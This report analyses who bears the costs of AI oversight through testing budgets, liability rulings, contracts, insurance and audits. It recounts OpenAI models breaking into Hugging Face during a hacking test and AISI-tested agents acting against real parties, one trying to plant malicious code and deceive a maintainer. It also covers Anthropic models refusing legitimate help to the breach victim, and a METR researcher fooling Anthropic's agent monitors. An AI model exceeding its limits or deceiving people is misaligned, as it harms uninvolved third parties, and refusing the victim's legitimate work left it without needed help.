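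Developers have offered help in the form of credits for their own products. In September OpenAI pledged $1 billion in credits for defenders with few resources, including open-source maintainers, according to Autobound (2026), which quotes The Register. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes an earlier offer of up to $1 million in credits, plus technical help, to US states and water utilities after attacks on water systems.

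Credits could help maintainers check reports and write fixes, though they can't pay salaries. They also cost OpenAI less than their face value. At OpenAI's reported 2025 compute margin of 70%, running $1 billion worth of requests would cost about $300 million.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company of about 200 people, hosts AI models and datasets. From 9 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI models broke into its systems while taking a test of their hacking skills. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the models ran code on 41 of the company's servers and copied four private code repositories.

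Hugging Face had to contain the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. Hugging Face also had to rebuild the affected machines and replace its credentials, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes. It found no sign of changes to public models or datasets.

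According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Hugging Face first tried to investigate the hack with Anthropic's models. The work required showing the models the attacker's code, and they refused much of it because their safety checks couldn't distinguish the victim from the attacker. The company switched to an open Chinese model on its own servers to go through more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face therefore bore the consequences of too little oversight at one developer and mistaken refusals at another.

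Several other organisations had work to do. JFrog, a software company, fixed a flaw in one of its products. The models had also used accounts on four other online services, and OpenAI (2026) promised to notify the owners. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help investigate, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour.

The published estimates cover only OpenAI's costs. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reports that OpenAI had used 3 million hours of processor time on its investigation by early August. Three experts valued this at $4 million to $15 million, and Forlini considers $7 million a safe guess. OpenAI may have taken the processors from its own research instead of buying more capacity, which would have delayed that research.

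Hugging Face's costs would have been mostly staff time. If 20 employees each spent four 40-hour weeks on the incident, at $60 an hour, the cost would be $192,000. That is small compared with OpenAI's bill, but the work would occupy a tenth of the company's staff for a month.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and a public record of what the agents had done. The computing power was meant to help Hugging Face's community build defences, so the sum isn't an estimate of the company's losses. As of late July, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The article points out that paying would set a price for a kind of accident that is likely to recur. OpenAI helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face trusted access to its models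 for security work.

*Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (Novak, 2026) reports that Delangue described the talks as "good conversations" and said he didn't want to sue. He added that a company of 200 people doesn't necessarily have the legal resources to do so. A small victim may therefore bear its own losses even when nobody disputes who caused them.

Better oversight might well have prevented this incident. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. The attack on Hugging Face began 12 days later. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". More computing power for monitoring wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the tool had already raised an alert.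 OpenAI would have had to accept the cost of interrupting its test.

### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced models can do. Its *Incident Report* covers a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times in July 2026 with several companies' models. In 10 of the runs, agents took actions against real people or organisations. AISI identified 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

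In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and deceive its maintainer into approving it. The maintainer noticed and refused. A member of the public also became suspicious and opened the code in a secure environment. GitHub, which hosts the project, helped AISI notify the users the agent had dealt with and remove what it had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm, and its report doesn't mention any compensation.

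AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this test as it ran, but is now introducing it. A maintainer who had never agreed to take part in the test did some of the oversight.

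The time these people spent on the incident was probably worth very little compared with AISI's budget. The burden may be larger later if maintainers have to treat every unfamiliar contributor as a possible attacker. They would then spend longer on each proposal, and honest newcomers would wait longer for an answer.

### What governments spend on testing

AISI had £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year. The UK's science and technology department planned to give it £60 million a year from then until 2029/30 to maintain current operations (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, this would raise the institute's annual budget from £60 million to £100 million.

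The US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. Congress gave it $10 million out of $55 million for AI work at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) lists a CAISI budget of $11 million and a request for $28 million in fiscal 2027. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Other sciences that depend on NIST might then bear some of the cost of testing AI, even if taxpayers paid no more in total.

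The EU's AI Office buys some of its expertise from outside. METR has a contract to help the office work out how to assess the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

### Donors and METR

METR is a US nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents and investigates whether their developers could lose control of them. It relies mostly on donations. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a fundraising initiative. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) says the money would pay for testing how well AI systems can act on their own. PulseAugur's AI-generated summary, *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations*, puts METR's share at about $17 million.

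METR accepts no money from AI companies or from donors who work at the leading ones, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers. Without these tokens, donors would have to pay for more computing. The tokens also give developers some influence, because a company that disliked METR's conclusions could stop supplying them. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, acknowledges in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that the organization is not immune from conflicting incentives.

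The UK's AISI is also one of METR's funders, so British taxpayers pay for some of METR's work. AISI intends to have METR independently review its July incident. METR would then be reviewing one of its own funders, and it could disclose that conflict of interest but could not entirely remove it.

Developers also make independent testing more expensive by competing for the same staff. Barnes writes that METR's hiring depends partly on how much money it can raise, especially because AI companies' pay has been "skyrocketing". If METR has to raise a researcher's salary by $100,000 to compete with a developer's offer, its donors pay the difference for the same amount of research.

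Taxpayers often share the cost of donations. If a tax deduction saves a donor 35 cents for each dollar given, a $1 million donation costs the donor $650,000 and the government $350,000.

Other groups depend on donors in the same way. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists three grants in 2026 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving to Epoch AI, which studies AI progress and tests models on difficult problems. The grants total $26.1 million, but the largest, $22.7 million, came in October and may cover several years.

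### How the sums compare

The table compares public and donor funding with some of what OpenAI spent or promised in 2026. The US fiscal year 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026, and the British financial year 2026/27 runs from April 2026 to March 2027.

| | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's budget | Fiscal 2026 | $10–11 million |
| AISI's planned budget, before the extra money | 2026/27 | £60 million (about $80 million) |
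| Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch AI | 2026 | $26.1 million |
| OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, computing only | July and early August 2026 | $4–15 million |
| OpenAI's credits for defenders | Six months from September 2026 | $1 billion at face value |

If the $7 million estimate is right, OpenAI spent about two thirds as much investigating one incident as the US government gave CAISI for a year. OpenAI has also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure, according to The Next Web. Even $200 billion spread over ten years would be $20 billion a year, about 250 times AISI's planned budget and almost 2,000 times CAISI's.

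These ratios show that the public bodies have little money to compete with developers for staff. They don't show that public testing is too small, because a test doesn't have to cost as much as the model, and developers give evaluators free access to models that were very expensive to train.

### Why the public might pay

The findings of a safety test benefit many people who have no contract with the developer. Suppose a test costs $1 million and shows that a new model can break into a common type of computer system. If 1,000 hospitals, banks and software projects can each avoid $5,000 of losses by acting on the result, the test is worth $5 million to them together. But none would pay $1 million for it alone, and each would prefer that the others pay. Economists call something like this a *public good*, which is a standard reason for using tax money. The same reasoning applies to curl's security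 fixes.

Independence is a second reason. A developer knows its own model best and can test it, but it also gains from a reassuring result. METR says independent funding helps keep its research accurate.

Public money can still end up with developers' owners. Suppose the developer in the example had planned to spend $400,000 on a similar test but cancels it because the government's test is free. Taxpayers have paid $1 million, but total spending on testing has risen by only $600,000. Because testing is a fixed cost, the developer's owners would probably keep the $400,000.

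METR's work shows how hard it can be to separate the benefit to a company from the benefit to the public. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software the company uses to monitor its AI agents. The researcher managed to disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. Donors paid for Anthropic to get a detailed security test, which companies normally hire consultants to do. But the public also learned that the monitors had weaknesses, which Anthropic might not have published if it had hired a consultant. The work was part of a wider assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and probably none of them would have paid for a comparison with its rivals.

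Developers also sometimes contribute to public programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic will offer up to £200 million in model credits to a British biosecurity initiative, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). That is more than three times AISI's planned annual budget, but the credits will probably cost the companies much less than that. Scientists who build tools around a particular model may also become paying customers later.

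Governments could recover the cost of testing by charging developers a fee, as some already do when drug companies apply for approval. If a public body set the fee and chose the tests, developers would have less influence over the results than when they hire their own auditors. A fixed fee would burden small developers most, so the government might base the fee on revenue or on the computing power used to train the model.

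## Liability, contracts and insurance when oversight fails

When nobody catches an AI system's mistake in time, the victim bears the loss unless someone else pays. A court may order the deployer or the developer to compensate the victim, a contract may move that bill to another company, and an insurer may cover part of it.

### Air Canada and later cases

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could apply for the discount within 90 days of the date on his ticket. But the airline didn't give the discount for trips already taken, and it refused to refund him.

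In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had suggested that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The duty to check therefore fell on the airline, as the deployer.

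The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The sum was also too small to justify spending much on oversight. If one chatbot answer in 10,000 led to such a payment, the airline would lose an average of about 8 cents per answer. That would easily justify a software filter, but not paying a person to spend a minute reviewing each answer.

Courts have also held users responsible. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted fake cases generated by ChatGPT.

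Two later US cases involved claims against companies further up the supply chain. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screened applications for employers, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her teenage son's death, and treated the app as a product for some of her claims. The company and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026. Neither ruling decided who was at fault, and a settlement sets no precedent, but both cases suggest that developers can't assume every claim will fall on deployers and users.

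### What developers' contracts require

Developers' contracts assign most of the checking of output to customers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make customers responsible for judging whether output suits their purpose and where human review is appropriate. Customers must also warn their own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) apply the same approach to its personal agents, known as dots. Users must provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agent does. If an agent buys the wrong thing, the user is responsible for the transaction and must raise the error with the bank. OpenAI's general consumer terms, as archived by ConductAtlas (2026), also require people to evaluate output before using or sharing it.

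The contracts limit what a customer can recover if something goes wrong. They also contain *indemnities*, promises to pay for legal claims that outsiders bring against the other party. The table compares Anthropic's current terms with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Usual limit on damages | Fees from the previous 12 months | Payments from the previous 12 months |
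| Claims the developer pays for | Infringement of intellectual property, such as copyright | Infringement of intellectual property |
| Claims the customer pays for | Those about its data or its breaches of certain usage rules | Those about its content, its breaches of the agreement or its own application |

OpenAI has since replaced that agreement. The version dated January 2026 still excludes indirect losses such as lost profits, and an automated summary by ConductAtlas gives the same 12-month limit.

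The tutoring company in the earlier examples pays OpenAI $20,000 a month, so it could usually recover at most $240,000. A start-up that had paid $500 could recover at most $500, even if the same fault had ruined it. The May 2025 agreement lifts the limit for gross negligence and deliberate misconduct, but a customer would have to prove one or the other.

The indemnities are less even than they look. If a parent sued OpenAI over something the homework helper told a child, the May 2025 agreement would require the tutoring company to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, because the claim would concern the company's own application. The 12-month limit doesn't apply to indemnities, so the company could owe far more than it could ever recover from OpenAI. Anthropic requires a narrower indemnity from its customers.

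Customers also bear the cost of some oversight mistakes. Anthropic may suspend a customer that it reasonably believes has broken its rules, and it accepts no liability for the resulting losses. A customer suspended by mistake is therefore unlikely to be compensated under the contract.

OpenAI withdraws its protection against copyright claims over output if the customer disabled, ignored or didn't use the relevant filters or safety features, which gives customers a direct financial reason to keep them on. Google Cloud likewise offers to cover copyright claims over its training data and its models' output if the customer follows responsible AI practices. For products it hasn't fully released, Google Cloud offers no indemnity and generally limits its liability to $25,000 at most, so customers who try new tools early take on more of the risk.

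### When the legal rule may not matter

An argument in economics suggests that these seemingly one-sided terms may harm customers less than one would expect. In "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960), Ronald Coase argued that if two parties can bargain without cost, they will reach the same efficient arrangement whichever of them is legally liable for a harm. Koichi Hamada applied similar reasoning to faulty products in "Liability Rules and Income Distribution in Product Liability" (1976). If buyers understand the risk and sellers compete, the price adjusts to the liability rule, so the choice of rule leaves neither buyers nor sellers better or worse off.

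Suppose a deployer pays $10 for each task an AI agent completes, and one task in 1,000 goes wrong and causes a $500 loss. The average loss is 50 cents per task. If the deployer bears it, each task costs the deployer $10.50 on average. If the law makes the developer pay instead, the developer raises its price to $10.50, and the deployer's total cost stays the same.

The liability rule wouldn't change the amount of oversight either. Suppose a monitor costs 20 cents per task and saves 25 cents in damages by preventing half of the failures. A liable developer would install it. If the deployer were liable instead, it would pay up to 25 cents more for a monitored agent, so the developer would still install the monitor. Anthropic's contract reflects this reasoning when it calls the limits on liability "an essential basis of the bargain", which implies that customers would pay more without them.

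### Where that argument fails

The argument depends on buyers knowing the risk. If the deployer thinks only one task in 10,000 goes wrong, it expects a loss of 5 cents and will pay at most 2.5 cents extra for the monitor. The developer then has no reason to install the monitor, although it would save more than it costs. Making the developer liable would solve this, because the developer would pay for failures whatever its customers believed.

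Bargaining also costs money. A company that spends $1 million a year on AI can ask its lawyers to negotiate a higher limit on damages, but one that spends $200 a month will accept the standard terms, probably without reading them. Anthropic can change those terms with 30 days' notice.

A bigger problem is that many victims never had a chance to bargain. Hugging Face didn't agree to take part in OpenAI's test, so no price could have compensated it in advance for the break-in. US *tort law* gives such victims some protection by letting them sue those who harm them. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a developer owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, whether or not they have a contract. The limit on damages in a customer's contract therefore doesn't generally bind an outsider.

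Winning such a case can still be hard. If a thief steals someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone whose model it was. Courts in different states may also disagree about whether a developer is liable for a criminal's misuse of its model, as they have about gun manufacturers. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that cases can take years, most settle before judgment, and some harms, such as election interference, don't fit easily into a claim for injury or property damage. They conclude that lawsuits should supplement regulation but can't replace it.

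Even a victim who wins in court may find that the company is *judgment-proof*, meaning that it can't pay. Suppose a developer worth $50 million has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $500,000. It won't spend $2 million a year to remove the risk, although doing so would prevent five times as much expected damage. An indemnity from a small deployer is likewise worth no more than the deployer's assets.

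A rich developer might also take too little care if it underestimates the danger. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that charging developers for the damage they cause doesn't lead to the right decisions when they are more optimistic than the public. If a developer puts the chance of a $1 billion disaster at 0.2% and the public puts it at 1%, the developer won't pay $5 million to prevent it, but the public would want it to. Guerreiro and colleagues favour a regulator that can require a limited trial before full release and then decide what happens next. This works only if the regulator estimates the danger better than the developer does.

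### Should the professional or the developer pay?

Oversight often needs effort from both the developer, who can make the model more reliable, and the user, who can check its output. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models how liability affects both parties' efforts.

In the model, a professional chooses between a safe option and a risky one. A lawyer, for example, can settle a case or take it to trial. The developer decides how much to spend on making its AI more reliable and sets a price. The lawyer sees the price but not the spending. If the lawyer buys the AI and it recommends a trial, the lawyer can pay to check that recommendation, though a check sometimes misses an error. If the trial goes badly, whoever is liable compensates the client, and the lawyer's reputation suffers regardless of who is liable.

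De Chiara and colleagues give a numerical example, with each unit treated here as $1,000. A trial earns the lawyer $4,000. It has a 30% chance of going badly, which costs the client $20,000 and the lawyer $4,000 in lost reputation. Without AI, a lawyer who is liable for the client's loss should settle, because the expected loss of $7,200 is more than the fee. A check costs $200 and catches 80% of the AI's unsound recommendations.

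Suppose the AI's reasoning is sound half the time and its recommendation is no better than a coin toss otherwise. When it recommends a trial, the chance of a bad result falls from 30% to 12.5%. The table shows the lawyer's expected gain in that case, calculated with the model's formulas.

| | Go to trial without checking | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer is liable | $1,000 | $1,867 |
| Developer is liable | $3,500 | $2,367 |

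A lawyer who is liable for an AI's mistakes checks its work before going to trial. If the developer has to compensate the client instead, the lawyer goes straight to trial, because checking costs money and might reveal a reason to give up the fee.

But when the lawyer is liable, the developer spends nothing on reliability. Lawyers can't see the improvement, so they won't pay more for it, and the developer doesn't pay for the harm either. If the developer were liable, it would raise the chance that the AI is sound from 50% to about 63%.

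The better rule depends on how good the AI already is. The next table shows the combined expected gain of the lawyer and the developer per case, after clients are compensated in full.

| How often the AI is sound before any new spending | Lawyer is liable | Developer is liable |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $196 | $0, because the developer doesn't sell |
| 50% | $1,120 | $987 |
| 80% | $2,044 | $2,189 |

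With these numbers, developer liability becomes the better rule at about 65%. At that point a liable lawyer would still benefit from checking, but the improvement in the AI is worth more than the check. For a very reliable AI, nobody would check under either rule, and making the lawyer liable would only remove the developer's reason to improve it. De Chiara and colleagues therefore conclude that making the professional liable can be the better rule only if it leads to checking.

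Better checking can also lead the developer to spend too little on reliability. If the developer is liable but expects the lawyer to catch 80% of unsound recommendations, each improvement in reliability saves it only a fifth as much in damages as it would without the lawyer's checks.

A compromise would make the lawyer liable unless they had checked the recommendation. The lawyer would then check more, but sometimes only to avoid liability. A court would also need proof of the check, and perhaps of what the lawyer found. Records that deployers keep to meet the AI Act's oversight duties might help prove that the lawyer checked, but they can't show how carefully.

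The model assumes that the liable party can pay, that courts award full compensation and that there is only one developer. Still, it helps in judging current contracts, which leave customers responsible for most mistakes. That can be efficient if customers check for mistakes, but the software company that doubled its output had people review a smaller share of its code changes. The case for these contracts would also be stronger if buyers could see how reliable each AI system was, which independent tests could show them. In the model, making the professional liable then gives the best result for both checking and reliability, because the developer can charge for improvements.

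The same reasoning may explain why developers cover copyright claims but not ordinary errors. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's 2023 promise to defend paying customers in copyright cases both attracts buyers and gives Microsoft a reason to prevent infringement. Developers control the training data and filters that affect copyright risk, but they have much less control over whether a lawyer checks a citation.

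### What insurers exclude and offer

Deployers can try to insure the risks that developers leave to them, but ordinary business policies may not cover those risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. The American insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion for claims over any actual or alleged use of AI.

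Insurers have good reason to worry that many customers will claim at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, it can expect to pay close to $10 million every year. If all the customers use the same model and a fault in it affects them all at once, the average annual payout is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one, which few insurers could survive.

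In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling AI policies, developed by a company called Armilla, that cover businesses facing claims because an AI tool performed worse than expected. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, the policy might pay. It might not pay for a single wrong answer from a chatbot that was performing as expected, so a deployer in Air Canada's position could still have to pay the claim itself.

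Insurance can also improve oversight, because an insurer can charge careless customers more or refuse to cover them. An insurer with many customers may even have more reason to invest in safety than any one of them does. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire insurance, where making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, and a company that insures the whole neighbourhood benefits from all of it. Similarly, if a $30 million safety project would save each of four developers $10 million, none would pay for it alone, but a company that insured all four would save $40 million in claims.

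Insurance works only if someone would otherwise have to pay for the harm, and a developer that victims can't successfully sue has little to insure. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a comment on policy proposals for California, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance without liability probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause.

### Who pays the auditor?

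Several proposals would have independent auditors check developers before anything goes wrong. In most of them, governments would license private organisations to certify developers, and the developers would choose and pay their own certifier. Supporters argue that private auditors understand the technology better than government agencies and can update their standards faster.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes how far these proposals have got. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors who report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot programme with up to five such organisations. A California bill that would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits failed this session.

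The main objection to developer-paid audits is that the auditor has a reason to go easy on the developer. If a developer pays $2 million a year and can hire someone else next year, a harsh report may cost the auditor that income. Competition between auditors could make this worse, because developers may prefer the most lenient one.

Supporters can reply that the government could take away a lax auditor's licence, and the auditor would then lose all its clients. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, and Fortune (2026) published an argument that AI verification could become a similar sign of credibility. These replies are reasonable, but the threat to an auditor's licence works only if the government can recognise a bad audit. That takes some of the expertise that the government is short of, and this shortage is the main argument for private auditors. A regulator could instead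 choose the auditors and bill developers, as with the testing fee described earlier.

Mistakes in certification matter more when certification also protects a developer from lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers who choose to join such a system be protected from tort liability when customers misuse their models. This would give developers a strong reason to join, but a victim of misuse could then recover money only from the person who misused the model, who might be untraceable or poor. If the auditor had been too lenient, the victim would bear the cost of that mistake.

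The Institute for Law & AI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. If an insurer providing $500 million of cover overlooked a problem that raised the chance of a full payout by one percentage point, its expected losses would rise by $5 million a year, so it has a much stronger reason to be strict than an auditor who risks only a fee. Developers would still pay for the inspection through their premiums.

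Insurers would still overlook some risks, though. The same insurer would lose no more from a $50 billion disaster than from a $500 million one, so it would have little reason to pay for precautions that only made the very worst disasters smaller. It would also have few past disasters on which to base a premium. And because an insurer pays only when the developer is liable, protecting developers from misuse claims would remove much of its reason to look for misuse. Fortune's article suggests that independent verification could help insurance markets develop, so insurers might pay for the audits and rely on the results.

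### Making developers cover each other's losses

Some disasters would be too expensive for any developer or insurer to cover. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when a leading developer causes a catastrophe it can't fully pay for, the other leading developers should pay the rest. The idea comes from US state funds that make insurance companies cover the obligations of a failed competitor.

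Suppose a developer causes $100 billion of damage and can pay only $40 billion. If three other developers cover the remaining $60 billion in shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, they pay $30 billion, $18 billion and $12 billion. If such a disaster has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, the developer with the largest share faces an expected cost of $30 million a year from its competitor's carelessness. That developer would have a reason to help the competitor become safer, perhaps by sharing its monitoring tools, or to press it to accept outside audits. Friedman suggests explicitly exempting such agreements from antitrust law, so that developers could be sure they were legal.

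Developers might take more risks if others share the cost of the damage. Friedman's main answer is that the others should pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money, so its owners would still lose everything first, as they would under the present rules. He adds that developers can already leave the excess damage to the public, and that competitors are better able to notice and resist recklessness. But he also worries that bankrupting a developer could interrupt important safety work or let a less careful company buy its technology, so he considers having the others pay sooner, with the responsible developer repaying them over time.

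Dividing the bill may be harder. Friedman wants riskier developers to pay more, and suggests estimating risk from computing power, model size and AI revenue. These mostly measure a developer's size. A large developer that doubled its spending on oversight would owe the same share as before, so the formula would need to include audit results or some other measure of care. It would then matter again who chose and paid the auditors.

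Competitors may also find it hard to monitor each other, since each has secrets to protect. The industry could not cover every disaster, either. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and damage on that scale would still fall mostly on the victims and taxpayers. He also acknowledges that the scheme would have little effect if courts rarely found developers liable.

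## Whether passing costs on weakens the incentive to oversee

A company that can pass on the cost of a check has more reason to run it, though it may not care how well the check works. A company will check too little if it gains little from preventing harm, or if its customers can't see the quality of its checks. People sometimes combine these three problems into one worry, that a company will stop taking oversight seriously if it can pass on the cost.

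### Adding a check when rivals don't

A company can rarely pass on the cost of a check that its competitors don't run. In the earlier example, three competing deployers each bought an AI service for $6.00 a unit, sold 100 units at $7.00 and earned $100. Suppose a safety check adds 10 cents to the cost of each unit and users won't pay more for a checked unit.

| Deployers that run the check | Rise in retail price | Loss of each deployer with the check | Gain of each deployer without it |
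|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.5¢ | $14.44 | $5.06 |
| Two | 5.0¢ | $9.75 | $10.25 |
| All three | 7.5¢ | $4.94 | – |

Checking 100 units costs $10, but if only one of the three deployers runs the check, it loses $14.44, because its rivals take some of its customers and their extra sales keep the price down. If all three run the check, each sells a little less, the price rises by three quarters of the check's cost per unit, and each deployer loses about half of what it spends on the check.

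The general result follows from the formula for each deployer's output. With units counted in hundreds, a deployer sells (10 − 3 × its own unit cost + its two rivals' unit costs) ÷ 4, and its profit in hundreds of dollars is the square of that number. Adding a dollar to its own unit cost reduces its output by 3/4. Because profit is output squared, a small increase in unit cost reduces profit by 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 times the increase multiplied by output. If both rivals' unit costs rise by the same amount, the deployer's output falls by only 1/4 per dollar and the multiple is 0.5.

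A deployer acting alone therefore bears too much of the cost, and would be more willing to run the check if it could pass more of that cost on.

A company can more easily pass on costs that don't appear on a bill, such as users' waiting time. If a check saves the developer one cent per answer but makes users lose three cents' worth of time, the developer may run it anyway. This leads to excessive or clumsy checking.

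### Common rules and the antitrust lawsuit

An insurer might offer each deployer a fixed discount of $8 for running the check. If all three deployers run it, each earns $103.06, compared with $100 if none do. But a deployer that drops the check while its rivals keep it earns $110.25. Each therefore has a reason to drop it, and without a rule none runs it. A law requiring the check would leave all three better off, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

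Users would still pay 7.5 cents more. If the deployers privately agreed to run the check, they would be competitors making an agreement that raises prices, which antitrust law exists largely to prevent.

A lawsuit filed in federal court in California on 18 September 2026 makes a similar complaint about slowing AI development. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other US subscribers. They say the companies reached an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September. That day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed.

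The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes a paid subscription less valuable. That would be another way to pass on the cost of caution without changing the price. They don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

That distinction makes economic sense because a government can weigh the subscribers' loss against the protection of everyone else, while companies that make a private agreement have a reason to consider mainly their own profits. The suit's claims are unproven, and public statements of support may not amount to an agreement. An agreement to run similar monitors would probably be easier to defend than an agreement to slow down, because the companies could still compete to build better models.

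The legal risk could discourage cooperation even if the plaintiffs lose. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations between companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the work didn't need to wait for an exemption.

### When others get the benefit

In the earlier example of human review, checking one output cost $5 and prevented an average loss of $8. If the firm bears only a quarter of that loss, each $5 review saves it only $2, so it stops reviewing. The firm is then $3 better off per output and its clients are $6 worse off, a combined loss of $3.

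Passing on part of the cost could solve this problem.

| Firm's share of the review cost | Firm's share of the loss | Firm's cost and saving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | $5 and $8 | It reviews |
| All | A quarter | $5 and $2 | It stops, although a review is worth its cost |
| A quarter | A quarter | $1.25 and $2 | It reviews |
| A quarter | All, with half as many errors | $1.25 and $4 | It reviews, although a review costs $1 more than it saves |

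A firm makes the right decision about oversight when it bears the same share of the cost as of the benefit, even if both shares are small. In practice the shares often differ, because a firm pays its reviewers but someone else may bear the loss from a missed error.

### One developer and several competing deployers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how these incentives work along a supply chain. One developer sells a model to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such mistakes cost the agencies money through fines or a damaged reputation, while the developer bears none of these costs directly. The companies make their decisions in this order:

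1. The developer decides how much to spend on making the model safer.
2. Each deployer negotiates its fee with the developer.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety work to add for its own product.
4. The deployers compete for customers, as in the Cournot example.

Safety work here means collecting training examples and training on them. Each extra example prevents fewer accidents than the last. The developer's examples help every deployer, but they suit a deployer's product less well than examples the deployer collects itself.

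Competition gives deployers a strong reason to do this safety work. With three deployers selling almost identical products, Tsoy's formulas give the same multiples as before. If one deployer alone slightly reduces its accident costs per unit, it gains 1.5 times what it saves (the reduction multiplied by its output), because it also takes customers from its rivals. If all three make the same reduction, each gains only 0.5 times what it saves. Deployers therefore do more safety work than would maximise the industry's combined profit. If doubling the training examples halves the remaining accident costs, they use about 73% more examples than would maximise that profit.

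Competition penalizes a deployer for a check that saves it nothing, but rewards it for preventing accidents it would have to pay for. But more competitors don't necessarily make products safer. Each firm sells less in a crowded market, so it gains less from lower accident costs. Under the same assumptions, each firm would do about a third less safety work with ten deployers than with three.

Industry profit is also a poor guide to how much safety work is best, because it leaves out harm to people whom nobody compensates. Tsoy's appendix shows how to account for uncompensated harm to consumers. In the three-deployer case, the deployers do too little safety work if that harm exceeds a quarter of their own accident losses, assuming that enough safety work could eliminate the harm. If they bear only a quarter of the total loss, as in the review example, they do about 60% of the safety work that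 is best overall.

A developer pays for safety training before deployers negotiate their fees, so the deployers don't have to repay its costs. Suppose the training costs $80,000 and would save each of three deployers $60,000 of their own safety work, or $180,000 in total. If the developer and deployers bargain as equals and the fees are fixed, the developer gets half of the saving, or $90,000, so the training is worthwhile for it.

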